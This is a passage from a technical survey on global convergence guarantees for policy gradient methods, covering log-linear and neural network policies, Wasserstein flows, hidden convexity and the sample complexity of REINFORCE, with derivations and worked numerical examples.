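The proof has three steps. The first rewrites the gradient. In the policy gradient theorem, the Q-value now appears together with the penalty, as Q_π + τ log π. By realizability, this sum equals τ g(s, a) · (θ − w_π) plus a term that depends only on the state, and that term drops out because ∇log π_θ averages to zero in every state. Since ∇log π_θ is the feature vector minus its mean under the policy, the result is

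∇V(θ) = τ/(1 − γ) · [ average of G_θ(s) over d_π ] · (θ − w_π),

where G_θ(s) is the Fisher information matrix in state s, or equivalently the covariance matrix of the features when the policy chooses the action.

The vector θ − w_π points from the improved policy's parameter to the current one, and the natural step would move straight back along it. The vanilla gradient is this vector multiplied by the averaged Fisher matrix. If the policy is nearly deterministic, the features hardly vary under it, so the matrix and the gradient are both close to zero. The matrix generalizes the factor π(a⋆) from the bandit.

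The second step bounds the gradient from below. Let λ(θ) be the smallest eigenvalue of G_θ(s), averaged over states drawn from ρ. Since d_π is at least (1 − γ)ρ, multiplying the formula by θ − w_π gives ‖∇V(θ)‖ ≥ τ λ(θ) ‖θ − w_π‖.

The third step bounds the gap from above. A version of the performance difference lemma for the penalised cost shows that the gap is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the divergence between the current and the improved policy, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. This divergence is at most a constant times ‖θ − w_π‖² in every state. Together,

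V(θ) − V⋆ ≤ e^{M} / (2(1 − γ) τ λ(θ)²) · ‖∇V(θ)‖²,

where M is the larger of R and 2(1 + γτR)/((1 − γ)τ), and R bounds the absolute value of the policy's log-density.

As in Bhandari and Russo's treatment of linear MDPs, the proof does not need a convex policy class, because it moves the parameter, not the policy, straight towards w_π. It also needs no concentrability coefficient, because all states share the same parameters. If the features vary in every direction under the policy in the states drawn from ρ, any error in θ shows up in the gradient there, even if it matters only in other states. This comes from realizability and does not hold for tables, where each state has its own parameters. One state's features then carry no information about the others, so λ(θ) is zero whenever there is more than one state.

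### Two conditions on the features

The inequality gives a rate only if R stays bounded and λ(θ) stays away from zero during descent. Chen and colleagues obtain both by showing that θ stays bounded. The penalised cost never rises along the flow, and it is at least −1/(1 − γ) plus τ times the divergence between the policy and μ, averaged over ρ. This averaged divergence therefore stays bounded. If it tends to infinity whenever θ does, θ also stays bounded. Whether that condition holds depends on the features.

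**Full affine span.** For every direction u and every state s, the set of actions that maximise u · g(s, a) must have probability zero under μ. As θ grows in a direction u, the policy concentrates on this set, so its divergence from μ grows without bound. For example, if g(a) = (cos a, sin a) for actions between −π and π, each direction has a single maximising angle. When θ has length 10, the policy's divergence from the uniform distribution is about 1.5. At length 100 it is about 2.7, and it keeps growing like half the logarithm of the length. The paper's full example uses several frequencies, with costs and transition probabilities that are linear in the features apart from a term that does not depend on the action.

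Linear MDPs in the strict sense violate this condition. Since transition probabilities add up to one, some linear combination of the features equals 1 for every action, so every action maximises that combination.

**Simplex features.** The second condition covers such cases. The features must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the requirement on maximising actions applies only to directions u whose components add up to zero. Adding the same number to all parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the Fisher matrix in the definition of λ(θ) with the average of g gᵀ under the policy, without subtracting the mean. The sum of the parameters stays constant during the flow, so θ cannot drift in the direction that the penalty does not control. Bernstein polynomials and certain softmax features built from kernels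 satisfy the condition. The simplest Bernstein case has the features 1 − a and a for actions a between 0 and 1.

For some ordinary features, such as hat functions, which interpolate linearly between grid points, the penalty does not keep the parameters bounded. With a grid at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and uniform μ, the parameter β(−1, 1, 1, −1) gives the score β to every action in the middle third and lower scores elsewhere. As β grows, the policy tends to the uniform distribution on the middle third, and its divergence from μ tends to log 3, about 1.1, so the penalty stays bounded. The proof therefore does not work for these features, though this does not show that descent fails.

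Under realizability and either condition, the gap at time t is at most e^{−t/C} times the initial gap, where C depends on the starting point.

### What the theorem leaves out

Finite action sets satisfy neither feature condition when there is more than one feature, because any single action has positive probability under μ and the divergence is bounded. This does not matter in a bandit, where w_π is a fixed vector w. The gradient formula implies that the distance from θ to w never grows along the flow, so θ stays bounded without help from the penalty. Adding an entropy penalty to the cost therefore removes the problem in the three-action example of Mei and colleagues. With τ = 0.5, gradient flow converges from any starting point to w = (−2, −4), where the best action has probability 0.98. This argument fails in an MDP because w_π changes with the policy.

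The constant C is also very large. Even if R were zero, M would be at least 2/((1 − γ)τ), which for γ = 0.9 is 20 when τ = 1 and 200 when τ = 0.1. The factor e^{M} would then be at least about 5 × 10⁸ for τ = 1 and 7 × 10⁸⁶ for τ = 0.1. The theorem gives only upper bounds, so descent may be much faster, but it proves only that the rate is exponential, not that it is fast enough to be practical.

The factor also makes the bound infinite as τ goes to zero, so the penalty cannot simply be removed at the end. The theorem assumes exact gradients and continuous time, while an actual run takes finite steps with estimated gradients. Realizability must hold exactly for every policy with bounded log-density. Chen and colleagues leave open how an approximation error would affect the rate.

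## Neural networks and other smooth parameterisations

A neural network policy computes a score for each action from the state, with the network's weights as the parameters θ. With a fixed number of weights, such policies generally form a class that is neither convex nor closed under policy improvement. Their scores are not linear in fixed features, so the result of Chen and colleagues for log-linear policies does not apply. Existing guarantees for these classes rely on assumptions about the Fisher information matrix, the width of the network, how the policy changes during training, or the map from parameters to occupancies.

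### A Fisher matrix bounded away from singular

The Fisher information matrix F(θ) is the average of ψ_θψ_θᵀ, where ψ_θ(s, a) = ∇log π_θ(a|s). *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* (2024) defines a policy class as Fisher-non-degenerate if there is a constant μ_F > 0 such that, for every θ, all eigenvalues of F(θ) are at least μ_F. Under this condition, any small change in θ changes the policy.

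A class can satisfy this condition and still contain only bad policies, so the guarantees need a second assumption, which concerns how well the class can express improvements. Let w_θ be the vector for which w · ψ_θ(s, a) best fits the advantage A_π(s, a), in squared error averaged over the states and actions that π = π_θ visits. The assumption is that the same fit is also good where an optimal policy goes:

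E⋆[ (A_π(s, a) − w_θ · ψ_θ(s, a))² ] ≤ ε_bias for every θ,

where E⋆ is the average over the states and actions that π⋆ visits. The literature calls the left-hand side the transferred compatible function approximation error.

The two assumptions together give gradient dominance with an error floor. The least-squares fit satisfies F(θ)w_θ = (1 − γ)∇V(θ), by the policy gradient theorem. (Using A_π instead of Q_π changes nothing there, because ψ_θ averages to zero in every state.) Since the eigenvalues of F(θ) are at least μ_F,

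‖w_θ‖ ≤ (1 − γ)‖∇V(θ)‖/μ_F.

A small gradient therefore implies that the fitted advantages are small. The performance difference lemma then links the advantages to the gap:

V(θ) − V(π⋆) = −1/(1 − γ) · E⋆[A_π] = −1/(1 − γ) · ( E⋆[w_θ · ψ_θ] + E⋆[A_π − w_θ · ψ_θ] ).

If ψ_θ has length at most G, the first average is at most G‖w_θ‖ in absolute value. The second is at most √ε_bias, because the absolute value of a mean never exceeds the root mean square. Hence

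V(θ) − V(π⋆) ≤ (G/μ_F) · ‖∇V(θ)‖ + √ε_bias/(1 − γ).

At a stationary point, the optimality gap is at most the floor. If V is β-smooth, the gap exceeds the floor by at most 2βG²/(μ_F²t) after t exact gradient steps, by the same argument as for the softmax bandit.

Liu et al. used these assumptions in 2020, and *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (Ding et al., 2021) applied them to methods with momentum. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (Fatkhullin et al., 2023) calls the resulting inequality a relaxed weak gradient dominance condition. Later work, up to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), keeps the two assumptions and mainly reduces the number of sampled runs needed.

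The approximation error takes the place of Bhandari and Russo's closure condition. In the two-state problem, let θ be a logistic function of an unconstrained parameter. At the top of the hump, θ = 0.325 and the Fisher matrix is the scalar θ(1 − θ) = 0.22, which is far from zero. The gradient there is zero, so the inequality bounds the gap by the approximation-error floor alone. "Right" is worse than "left" in the left state and better in the right state, but ψ_θ is the same in both states, so it cannot fit advantages of opposite signs. The floor is 6.4, and the actual gap is 5.5.

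### Gaussian policies, softmax policies and the number of weights

The Fisher condition is easiest to verify for Gaussian policies. Suppose the action is a real number drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ · φ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ, where φ(s) is a feature vector. Then ψ_θ(s, a) = (a − θ · φ(s))φ(s)/σ², and F(θ) is the average of φφᵀ over d_π, divided by σ². Since d_π ≥ (1 − γ)ρ, the eigenvalues of F(θ) are at least (1 − γ)/σ² times the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ρ. This bound does not depend on θ, and it is positive whenever the features of the initial states span the feature space, which an engineer can check before training. Because ψ_θ grows with the distance between the action and the mean, the proof also needs some limit on that distance, for example by keeping θ in a bounded set.

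The second assumption is harder to meet, even in linear-quadratic control. In the earlier one-dimensional problem with next state x + u, let the controller choose u = −kx plus noise with σ = 0.1. At the best value, k = 0.414, the floor is 0.034, which is exactly what the noise adds to the total cost. At k = 1 the floor is 0.97, although the gap is only 0.63. The floor comes from the curvature of Q in the action, because w · ψ_θ is linear in the action and misses the quadratic part of the advantage. That part is almost always in the favourable direction, since a convex Q lies above its tangent, but a squared error ignores the sign. The constant ε_bias has to hold at every θ, so the theorem gives a large floor for a problem in which gradient descent on k has no bad stationary point.

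Softmax policies do not satisfy the Fisher condition. In a tabular softmax policy, adding the same constant to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so F(θ) is always singular. Fixing one parameter per state removes this redundancy, but F(θ) still becomes nearly singular near deterministic policies, and Fatkhullin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold there. According to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, the condition cannot hold for all softmax parameters without constraints on the architecture or regularisation.

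Wide networks tend to violate it for reasons of counting:

- With finitely many states and actions, F(θ) has rank at most |S|(|A| − 1). A network with more weights than that has a singular Fisher matrix at every θ.
- If two neurons are identical, raising the output weight of one and lowering that of the other leaves the policy unchanged. A neuron that is inactive in every visited state contributes nothing at all.
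- The eigenvalues of F(θ) add up to the average of ‖ψ_θ‖², which is at most G². With p parameters, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most G²/p, and the factor G/μ_F in the inequality is at least p/G. For G = 1 and a million weights, the bound on the gap is at least a million times the gradient norm.

The two assumptions are thus hard to satisfy together. A rich class, such as a softmax table or a large network, makes the approximation error small but has flat directions. The softmax table is the extreme case, since ψ_θ fits every advantage function exactly and the Fisher matrix is singular.

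The assumptions that replace convexity of the policy class can only be partly checked. One can estimate F(θ) at the parameters visited during a run, but an estimate from fewer samples than weights is always singular. The approximation error is an average over the states of an optimal policy, which is unknown until the problem is solved. A large error also does not imply failure, as in the four-action bandits of Mei and colleagues.

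### Very wide two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues avoid the Fisher condition by taking networks so wide that they behave almost like linear functions of their weights. They write each pair of a state and an action as a vector x of length 1 with d components. The network computes

f(x; W) = (1/√m) · Σ_r b_r · max(0, W_r · x),

where r runs over m neurons. The signs b_r are +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed. Training changes only the weight vectors W_r, which start as random Gaussian vectors of length about 1. The policy is the softmax of f over the actions.

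A second network of the same shape, with the same initial weights, learns the Q-function of the current policy by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate at each state towards the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate at the next state. The method uses this estimate in a plain gradient step on the policy's weights, so it is an actor-critic version of vanilla policy gradient, not REINFORCE. After each step, it projects the weights onto a ball of radius R around their initial values.

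A neuron contributes b_r W_r · x/√m to the output only when W_r · x is positive, so the output is linear in the weights as long as no neuron switches on or off. In a wide network few neurons switch. If a total movement of R is spread equally over m neurons, each weight vector moves by R/√m, which is 0.002 for a million neurons and R = 2. For d = 10, the initial value of W_r · x has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a movement of 0.002 can switch only about 0.5% of the neurons for a given input. The output can still change by more than 1, because the small changes add up over a million neurons.

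Such a policy is close to a log-linear policy whose features record which neurons were active at the start. The network for Q starts from the same weights, so it has nearly the same features, and its estimate has the form that the policy's gradient can use. Wang and colleagues describe the two networks as compatible. The policies do not form a convex class, but the score functions f that the network can produce nearly do, because averaging two sets of weights nearly averages the scores.

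### From stationary points to good policies

The analysis of the vanilla method has two parts. The first shows that the method approaches a stationary point. With T updates of step size 1/√T, the smallest expected squared length of the projected gradient is of order 1/√T if the network is wide enough and each gradient estimate averages about √T samples. Each step lowers the cost by an amount proportional to the step size times the squared length, and the total decrease cannot exceed the initial gap. Since the step sizes sum to √T, the average squared length is at most a constant divided by √T.

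Errors in the estimate of Q determine the required width m. They enter the bound multiplied by √T and shrink only like m^{−1/8}, so the theorem requires a width of order T⁸R¹⁸ to make them negligible. For ten updates and R = 2, this is about 2.6 × 10¹³ neurons, ignoring constants, so the result describes a large-width limit and not a network that anyone could train.

The second part bounds the cost at a stationary point, and it does not depend on how the method got there. Let π be the policy at a stationary point θ̂, and define

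g(s, a) = d_π⋆(s)/d_π(s) · ( π⋆(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1 ).

This function compares how often the optimal policy takes action a in state s with how often it would do so if it acted like π in that state, in both cases relative to π's own frequency. The performance difference lemma gives

V(π) − V(π⋆) = −1/(1 − γ) · E_π[ A_π(s, a) g(s, a) ],

where E_π averages over the states and actions that π visits. Let φ̂(x) be the gradient of f in the weights at θ̂. Stationarity means that E_π[A_π φ̂ · (θ − θ̂)] ≥ 0 for every θ in the ball, since otherwise moving towards θ would lower the cost. Adding this nonnegative term (over 1 − γ) to the right-hand side, and using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives for costs between −C and C

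V(π) − V(π⋆) ≤ 2C/(1 − γ)² · min over θ of ‖g − φ̂ · (θ − θ̂)‖,

where the norm is the root mean square under π. A stationary point is thus nearly optimal if some change of the weights within the ball alters the scores by approximately g. If the function to be fitted belongs to the class that infinitely wide networks of this kind can represent, the remaining gap is of order R^{3/2}m^{−1/4}.

Combining the two parts gives a rate of 1/T^{1/4} for the gap in cost, because this gap is proportional to the length of the projected gradient and the theorem bounds the square of that length. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many updates.

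The difficulty of the problem reappears in the condition on g. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the policy takes the better action with probability 0.01. Then g is 99 for the better action and −1 for the other, so the weights must be able to change the difference between the two scores by 100. Two points in the ball are at most 2R apart and φ̂ has length at most 1, so an exact fit needs R ≥ 25. The factor R¹⁸ in the width is then about 10²⁵. An exact fit is also impossible at a stationary point when the only optimal policy is deterministic, because a softmax of bounded scores is never deterministic. The theorem allows for this by adding the fitting error to the bound.

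Wang and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. The requirement that the network class contain the Q-function of every policy is similar to the realizability that other results assume. But the condition on g depends on the optimal policy's occupancy and on the stationary point that the run reaches, so nobody can check it in advance.

The natural gradient does not need this condition. Wang and colleagues prove that the cost itself approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, without the vanilla analysis's assumption that the gradient of V is Lipschitz continuous. The estimated Fisher matrix may not be invertible in a wide network, so the method finds its direction by solving a least-squares problem over the ball. Each update changes the scores by approximately −η times the estimated Q-function, with η = 1/√T, so the network only has to represent Q-functions. A factor multiplying the scores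 grows with each update, so the policy can approach a deterministic one even though the weights stay in the ball.

The proof tracks the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy to the optimal one, averaged over the states that π⋆ visits. The initial policy is uniform, so this divergence starts at no more than log|A|. Apart from error terms, each update lowers it by η(1 − γ) times the current optimality gap. Since the divergence cannot fall below zero, the gap must become small. The errors are measured under the current policy's distribution, but the bound depends on their size under that of π⋆. The theorem therefore assumes bounded concentrability coefficients for states and actions at every update, which again one cannot verify beforehand.

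### Infinitely many neurons

The features in Wang and colleagues' networks hardly change during training, which is one reason to doubt that these networks resemble those used in practice. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, study a different limit, in which the sum over N neurons is divided by N instead of √N. Neurons then have to move by an amount that does not shrink with N to change the output, so the features do change. As N grows, the network's state becomes a probability distribution ν over the weights of a single neuron, and the score is the average of that neuron's output under ν.

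With very small steps, vanilla policy gradient becomes a Wasserstein gradient flow that transports ν. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Earlier proofs of global optimality in supervised learning relied on the loss being convex in the network's output and the output being linear in ν. Agazzi and Lu point out that this argument fails in reinforcement learning, both because the total cost is not convex in the policy and because the softmax is not linear in the scores. They instead add an entropy penalty and rely on the richness of the network.

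The idea is visible in the bandit case. Let each neuron's output be an outer weight times h(a; v), where v is the neuron's inner weight vector. Suppose that ν is a fixed point of the flow and gives positive probability to every region of weight space. The derivative of the cost with respect to the outer weight must then vanish for every v:

∫ h(a; v) · [ c(a) + τ log π(a) − V ] π(a) da = 0 for every v.

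If the functions h(·; v) together can approximate every square-integrable function, only zero is orthogonal to all of them, so the bracket is zero for every action. Then π(a) is proportional to exp(−c(a)/τ), the optimal policy for the penalised problem. In an MDP, Q_π replaces c, and the conclusion is that π equals its own improved policy.

With N neurons, stationarity gives this equation for only N values of v, and many nonzero functions satisfy N such equations. Full support of ν therefore replaces convexity of the policy class as the required condition, and it needs infinitely many neurons. Full support is easy to arrange at the start of training and the flow preserves it for any finite time, but it could still be lost in the limit of the flow. In the bandit, Agazzi and Lu resolve this problem by showing that the flow avoids every fixed point that is not a global optimum. Their guarantee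 concerns fixed points and does not imply that a network of practical size gets close to the limit.

### Moving actions instead of weights

A Wasserstein flow can also act on the policy directly. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, consider actions in ℝⁿ and treat the distribution π(·|s) in each state as the object to optimise. The cost of an action is a bounded function plus a quadratic penalty β‖a‖²/2, and there is an entropy penalty with weight τ. One update takes an action a from the current policy and replaces it by

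a − η∇_a Q_π(s, a) + √(2τη) · ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. Each sampled action moves down the slope of the Q-function and receives a random kick. As the step size η goes to zero, the distribution follows the gradient flow of the penalised cost in the Wasserstein geometry.

The penalised cost is not convex in the policy. The proof bounds the gap to the optimum by the gradient through the Bellman equation, in three steps:

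1. The policy improvement step for the penalised problem gives the Gibbs policy p_π, whose density is proportional to exp(−Q_π/τ). The Bellman error in state s, V_π(s) − (T V_π)(s), equals τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from p_π in that state.
2. The Gibbs policy satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the divergence: the squared Wasserstein gradient of the divergence is at least 2α times the divergence itself, for some α > 0. A small policy gradient therefore implies a small Bellman error.
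3. The Bellman optimality operator T shrinks the largest difference between two value functions by a factor of γ. If E is the largest gap V_π(s) − V⋆(s) over all states, the Bellman error in any state is at least that state's gap minus γE. In the state with the largest gap, it is at least (1 − γ)E.

The value in each state falls at least as fast as the squared gradient there, so E decreases at a rate of at least 2τα(1 − γ)E and shrinks exponentially. With a constant step size, the discrete updates converge geometrically to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size is proportional to η.

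The log-Sobolev inequality replaces the 2019 theorem's assumption that Q is convex in the action. In the earlier single-decision example with cost a² + 5 sin² a, gradient descent on a can get stuck near 2.45. Here β = 2, and the 5 sin² a term lies between 0 and 5. For τ = 1 the inequality holds with α = 2e⁻⁵, about 0.013, and the gap shrinks by at least a factor of e every 37 units of time. The noise carries actions over the hump in the cost, and in the limit the density near 2.45 is about e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, of the density at 0. For τ = 0.5, where the noise is weaker, the guaranteed rate is about 150 times slower.

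In an MDP, the worst-case convergence rate shrinks quickly as τ decreases. If the bounded part of the cost varies by 1, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the initial policy is the Gaussian that matches the quadratic penalty, the guaranteed rate is 0.2 · e^{−10/τ}, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ for τ = 1 and 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for τ = 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove much faster convergence near the optimum, at rate 2μ for any τ, if the optimal Q-function is strongly convex in the action with constant μ. They also note that continuous-time natural policy gradient converges at rate τ from the start, under a stronger condition on the initial policy. With continuous actions, natural policy gradient requires integrating over all actions or sampling from the reweighted distribution, whereas the Wasserstein update only moves samples.

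The theorem needs no coverage assumption. As with the natural gradient, the occupancy cancels from the update, so every state improves at its own rate. Šiška and Zhang (2026), in *A note on convergence of Wasserstein policy optimization*, prove a similar result for finitely many states. They compare averages over states instead of the worst state. Their rate is proportional to the smallest ratio of ρ(s) to d_π⋆(s), so it is positive only if ρ covers the states that an optimal policy visits. They also assume that the flow has a sufficiently regular solution, which Zhu and colleagues prove.

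One can check these assumptions from a model of the problem without knowing an optimal policy. Costs must be bounded apart from the penalty, and costs and transition probabilities must vary smoothly with the action. A system whose next state is a smooth function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise qualifies if that function's first derivatives in the action are bounded and do not change too fast. However, the theorem requires that the policy can be any distribution over actions in any state. The class of all such policies is convex and closed, although the proof does not use straight-line paths within it. A neural network algorithm has to approximate the flow within a restricted class, and the theorem does not cover the approximation error.

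### Hidden convexity

Hidden convexity means that the total cost is linear in the occupancy shares λ(s, a) = d_π(s)π(a|s), a property that the 2020 variational policy gradient paper combined with the assumption that parameters and occupancies correspond one to one. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, use a local version of that assumption. Their results cover any concave reward function of λ, which includes the ordinary total cost after a change of sign. Write λ(θ) for the occupancy of π_θ, and let θ⋆ be the parameter of an optimal policy. For every θ, they require that:

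- the map from parameters to occupancies be one to one between a neighbourhood of θ and a neighbourhood of λ(θ) within the set of occupancies;
- the inverse map be Lipschitz with the same constant ℓ everywhere, so that a small change in occupancy needs only a proportionally small change in the parameters;
- the neighbourhood of λ(θ) contain the start of the segment from λ(θ) to λ(θ⋆), with a minimum length that does not depend on θ.

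For the ordinary cost, gradient dominance follows in a few lines. Choose a small α > 0 and let θ_α be the parameter near θ whose occupancy is (1 − α)λ(θ) + αλ(θ⋆). Since the cost is linear in λ,

V(θ_α) = V(θ) − α(V(θ) − V(θ⋆)).

Two probability distributions are at most √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so ‖θ_α − θ‖ ≤ √2 ℓα. A parameter change of this size can lower the cost by at most √2 ℓα‖∇V(θ)‖ plus a term of order α². Dividing by α and letting α go to zero gives

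V(θ) − V(θ⋆) ≤ √2 ℓ ‖∇V(θ)‖.

This proof moves towards the optimal occupancy rather than towards the improved policy, as Bhandari and Russo's does, so the policy class only has to contain an optimal policy and the steps towards it. But these steps are harder to find in a restricted class than state-by-state averages.

The two-state problem shows why. Averaging the occupancies of "always left" and "always right" with equal weights gives the left state a share of 0.52, of which 0.06 is for playing "right", and the right state a share of 0.48, of which 0.44 is for playing "right". The resulting policy plays "right" with probability 0.12 in the left state and 0.92 in the right state. Its cost is 3.3, halfway between the two original policies' costs of 5.4 and 1.2. This policy is nearly "stay put", which no single θ can express. The policy at θ = 0.5 costs 6.3.

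Averaging the occupancies of policies generally averages their action probabilities with weights that differ from state to state, because each policy gets more weight in the states it visits more often. A class that uses the same probabilities in several states is convex in the sense of the 2019 theorem, but it usually does not contain these weighted averages. Hidden convexity is therefore often a stronger requirement than class convexity, and in practice it requires nearly independent control over the action probabilities in each state.

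If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the inverse map divides λ(s, a) by d_π(s), which is at least (1 − γ)ρ(s). The assumption therefore holds if ρ covers every state, with a Lipschitz constant that grows as the coverage gets worse. Barakat and colleagues state the assumption for softmax policies, where it is harder to satisfy. A softmax table with a parameter for every state and action is not one to one, because of the flat direction in each state. Even without that direction, the inverse map becomes arbitrarily steep as the policy approaches a deterministic one. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to the probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 100 at p = 0.01 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001. The assumption can then hold only on a bounded set of parameters.

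Barakat and colleagues describe the assumption as strong and delicate to relax beyond the tabular case. They fit the occupancy with a parametric family of distributions, so the estimation error depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of states. For general smooth policies, they prove convergence to a stationary point without the assumption. Their global optimality guarantee still depends on it, and checking it for a neural network would require knowing the occupancy of every policy in the class, including an optimal one.

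## Sampled gradients and the REINFORCE estimator

Most of the guarantees so far assume exact gradients. With REINFORCE, the noise in the estimate ĝ limits the step size. Because the policy also generates its own data, a few unlucky samples can make it almost stop taking a good action.

### Variance, step size and batch size

If V is L-smooth and ĝ is unbiased, the step θ − ηĝ changes the expected cost by at most

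−η‖∇V‖² + (L/2) η² E‖ĝ‖².

With an exact gradient, E‖ĝ‖² equals ‖∇V‖², and every step size below 2/L lowers the cost. With a sampled gradient, E‖ĝ‖² also includes the variance of the estimate. Let the noise-to-signal ratio, NSR, be this variance divided by ‖∇V‖². The bound then guarantees a lower expected cost only if

η < 2/(L(1 + NSR)).

Averaging m independent runs divides the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) by m. Near a stationary point, the gradient approaches zero but the variance of its estimate often does not, so policy gradient with a constant step size eventually stops making progress and the parameters fluctuate.

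In a softmax bandit with costs 0 and 1, the NSR is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the zero-cost action. This is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.99. Adding 1 to both costs leaves the problem and the exact gradient unchanged but raises these values to 9 and 400. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average cost under the current policy, from each observed cost. The estimate remains unbiased because ∇log π averages to zero in every state. With the average-cost baseline, the NSR at p = 0.99 is 97 for both pairs of costs.

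### Committing to the worse of two actions

Suppose a bandit has two actions with costs of −2 and −1, so action 1 is better. The learner starts with equal probabilities and uses η = 1. Since both costs are negative, each draw raises the probability of the action drawn, even if it is the worse one.

The sampled natural gradient method raises the score of the drawn action by η times its reward divided by its probability. If the first three draws are all action 2, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, then 0.958, then 0.985. The probability of drawing action 2 in every round is 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.958 × 0.985 × …, so in about 41% of runs the learner never tries the better action. With exact gradients, the same method always reaches the optimum here.

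Vanilla policy gradient takes smaller steps as an action's probability approaches one, because its step contains the factor 1 − π(a). After t draws of action 2 in a row, action 1 therefore still has a probability of about 1/(2t). The probability of drawing only action 2 is about 5% for the first 100 rounds and 0.5% for the first 10,000, and it tends to zero. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* defines the committal rate as the speed at which an action's probability approaches one if the learner draws nothing else. If the remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^p for some p > 1, its sum over rounds is finite and the learner can keep drawing the same action forever.

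With a large step size, the vanilla method can repeat one action for a very long time before trying the other. With η = 10, a first draw of action 2 lowers the probability of action 1 to about 1/22,000, and every further draw of action 2 lowers it again. Half of all runs start this way, and half of those have still not tried action 1 after 1.1 billion rounds. If the costs were 1 and 2 instead, each draw would lower the probability of the action drawn, so the method could not get stuck this way.

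### A general condition on the estimator

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, replaced the usual assumption of bounded variance with a weaker one, the ABC condition. For some constants A, B, C ≥ 0 and every θ, it requires

E‖ĝ‖² ≤ 2A(V(θ) − V⋆) + B‖∇V_H(θ)‖² + C,

where V_H is the cost of runs cut off after H steps and V⋆ is the lowest cost in the policy class. The A term allows noise that fades as the policy improves, and the C term allows noise that does not. In the bandit with costs 0 and 1, E‖ĝ‖² is 2p²(1 − p) and the optimality gap is 1 − p, so A = 1 and B = C = 0 suffice.

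The condition holds for any policy class whose average squared score, E‖∇log π_θ‖², is at most some G² in every state. For a batch of m runs, the constants are then A = 0, B = 1 − 1/m and C = ν/m, where ν depends on the estimator. The estimator ĝ used here multiplies each score by the costs that follow it, and has ν = G²c²/(1 − γ)³ for costs of absolute value at most c. Yuan and colleagues call it GPOMDP and reserve the name REINFORCE for a cruder version that multiplies the sum of all scores by the total cost of the run. For runs of H steps, that version has ν = HG²c²/(1 − γ)², which is ten times larger when γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000.

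These constants are worst-case values. In the workshop with a softmax table, G² is at most 1/2, so ν is 4,500. If the owner maintains the machine half the time, the squared gradient length is 4, so under this bound it could take over 1,000 runs to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

If V is also smooth and the error from cutting off the runs is small, the descent inequality gives a sample count. Leaving that error aside, summing over T steps for A = 0 gives

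average of E‖∇V‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT(2 − LBη)) + LCη/(2 − LBη),

where Δ is the initial gap. Making the second term of order ε² requires a step size of order ε², and making the first equally small then requires T of order ε⁻⁴. Since H only has to grow like log(1/ε), REINFORCE reaches a gradient of length ε with about ε⁻⁴ sampled steps, up to logarithms. Halving ε takes about 16 times as many. With exact gradients, A = C = 0 and the count is ε⁻².

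The theorem allows any batch size, including a single run. Doubling the batch halves C, which permits twice the step size and half the updates, so the total number of runs stays the same. This holds until the step size reaches the limit set by smoothness.

### From a stationary point to a global guarantee

The ε⁻⁴ count concerns the gradient, not the cost. For a global guarantee, Yuan and colleagues add the relaxed gradient dominance that holds for policies whose Fisher matrix stays away from singular:

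ε′ + ‖∇V_H(θ)‖ ≥ 2√μ (V(θ) − V⋆),

with constants μ > 0 and ε′ ≥ 0. If ε′ is zero or of order ε, about ε⁻³ samples bring the expected gap below order ε at the best iterate. A larger ε′ sets a floor on the gap.

Tracking the gap δ directly takes fewer samples than finding a point with a small gradient and applying the inequality there, which would take ε⁻⁴. Each step lowers δ by an amount of order ηδ² and adds noise of order η². The noise stays below the progress at δ = ε if η is of order ε². Since each step raises 1/δ by an amount of order η, reaching δ = ε takes about 1/(ηε) = ε⁻³ steps. If the inequality has the squared gradient on the left, as in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the count falls to ε⁻¹.

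Neither result is limited to tabular policies. Tabular softmax policies do not satisfy the relaxed inequality with a fixed μ, because an unlucky run can make the probability of the best action very small.

### REINFORCE on softmax tables

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE*, gave the first global guarantee for REINFORCE with a single run, or a batch of fixed size, per update. Earlier results needed exact gradients or ever larger batches. Their proof adds a log-barrier penalty, which keeps every action's probability away from zero:

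V(θ) − λ/(|S||A|) · Σ_{s,a} log π_θ(a|s).

Agarwal and colleagues had shown for exact gradients how this penalty turns a small gradient into a small gap. The partial derivative of the penalised cost with respect to θ_{s,a} is

d_π(s) π(a|s) A_π(s, a)/(1 − γ) + (λ/|S|)(π(a|s) − 1/|A|).

If every such derivative is at most λ/(2|S||A|) in absolute value, then any action with a negative advantage has a probability above 1/(2|A|). Otherwise both terms of the derivative would be negative, and their sum would exceed that limit in absolute value. Solving for the advantage then shows that it is at least −(1 − γ)λ/(|S|d_π(s)). By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most λ/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio of d_π⋆ to ρ. In the workshop, where that ratio is 1.9, the gap is at most 19λ.

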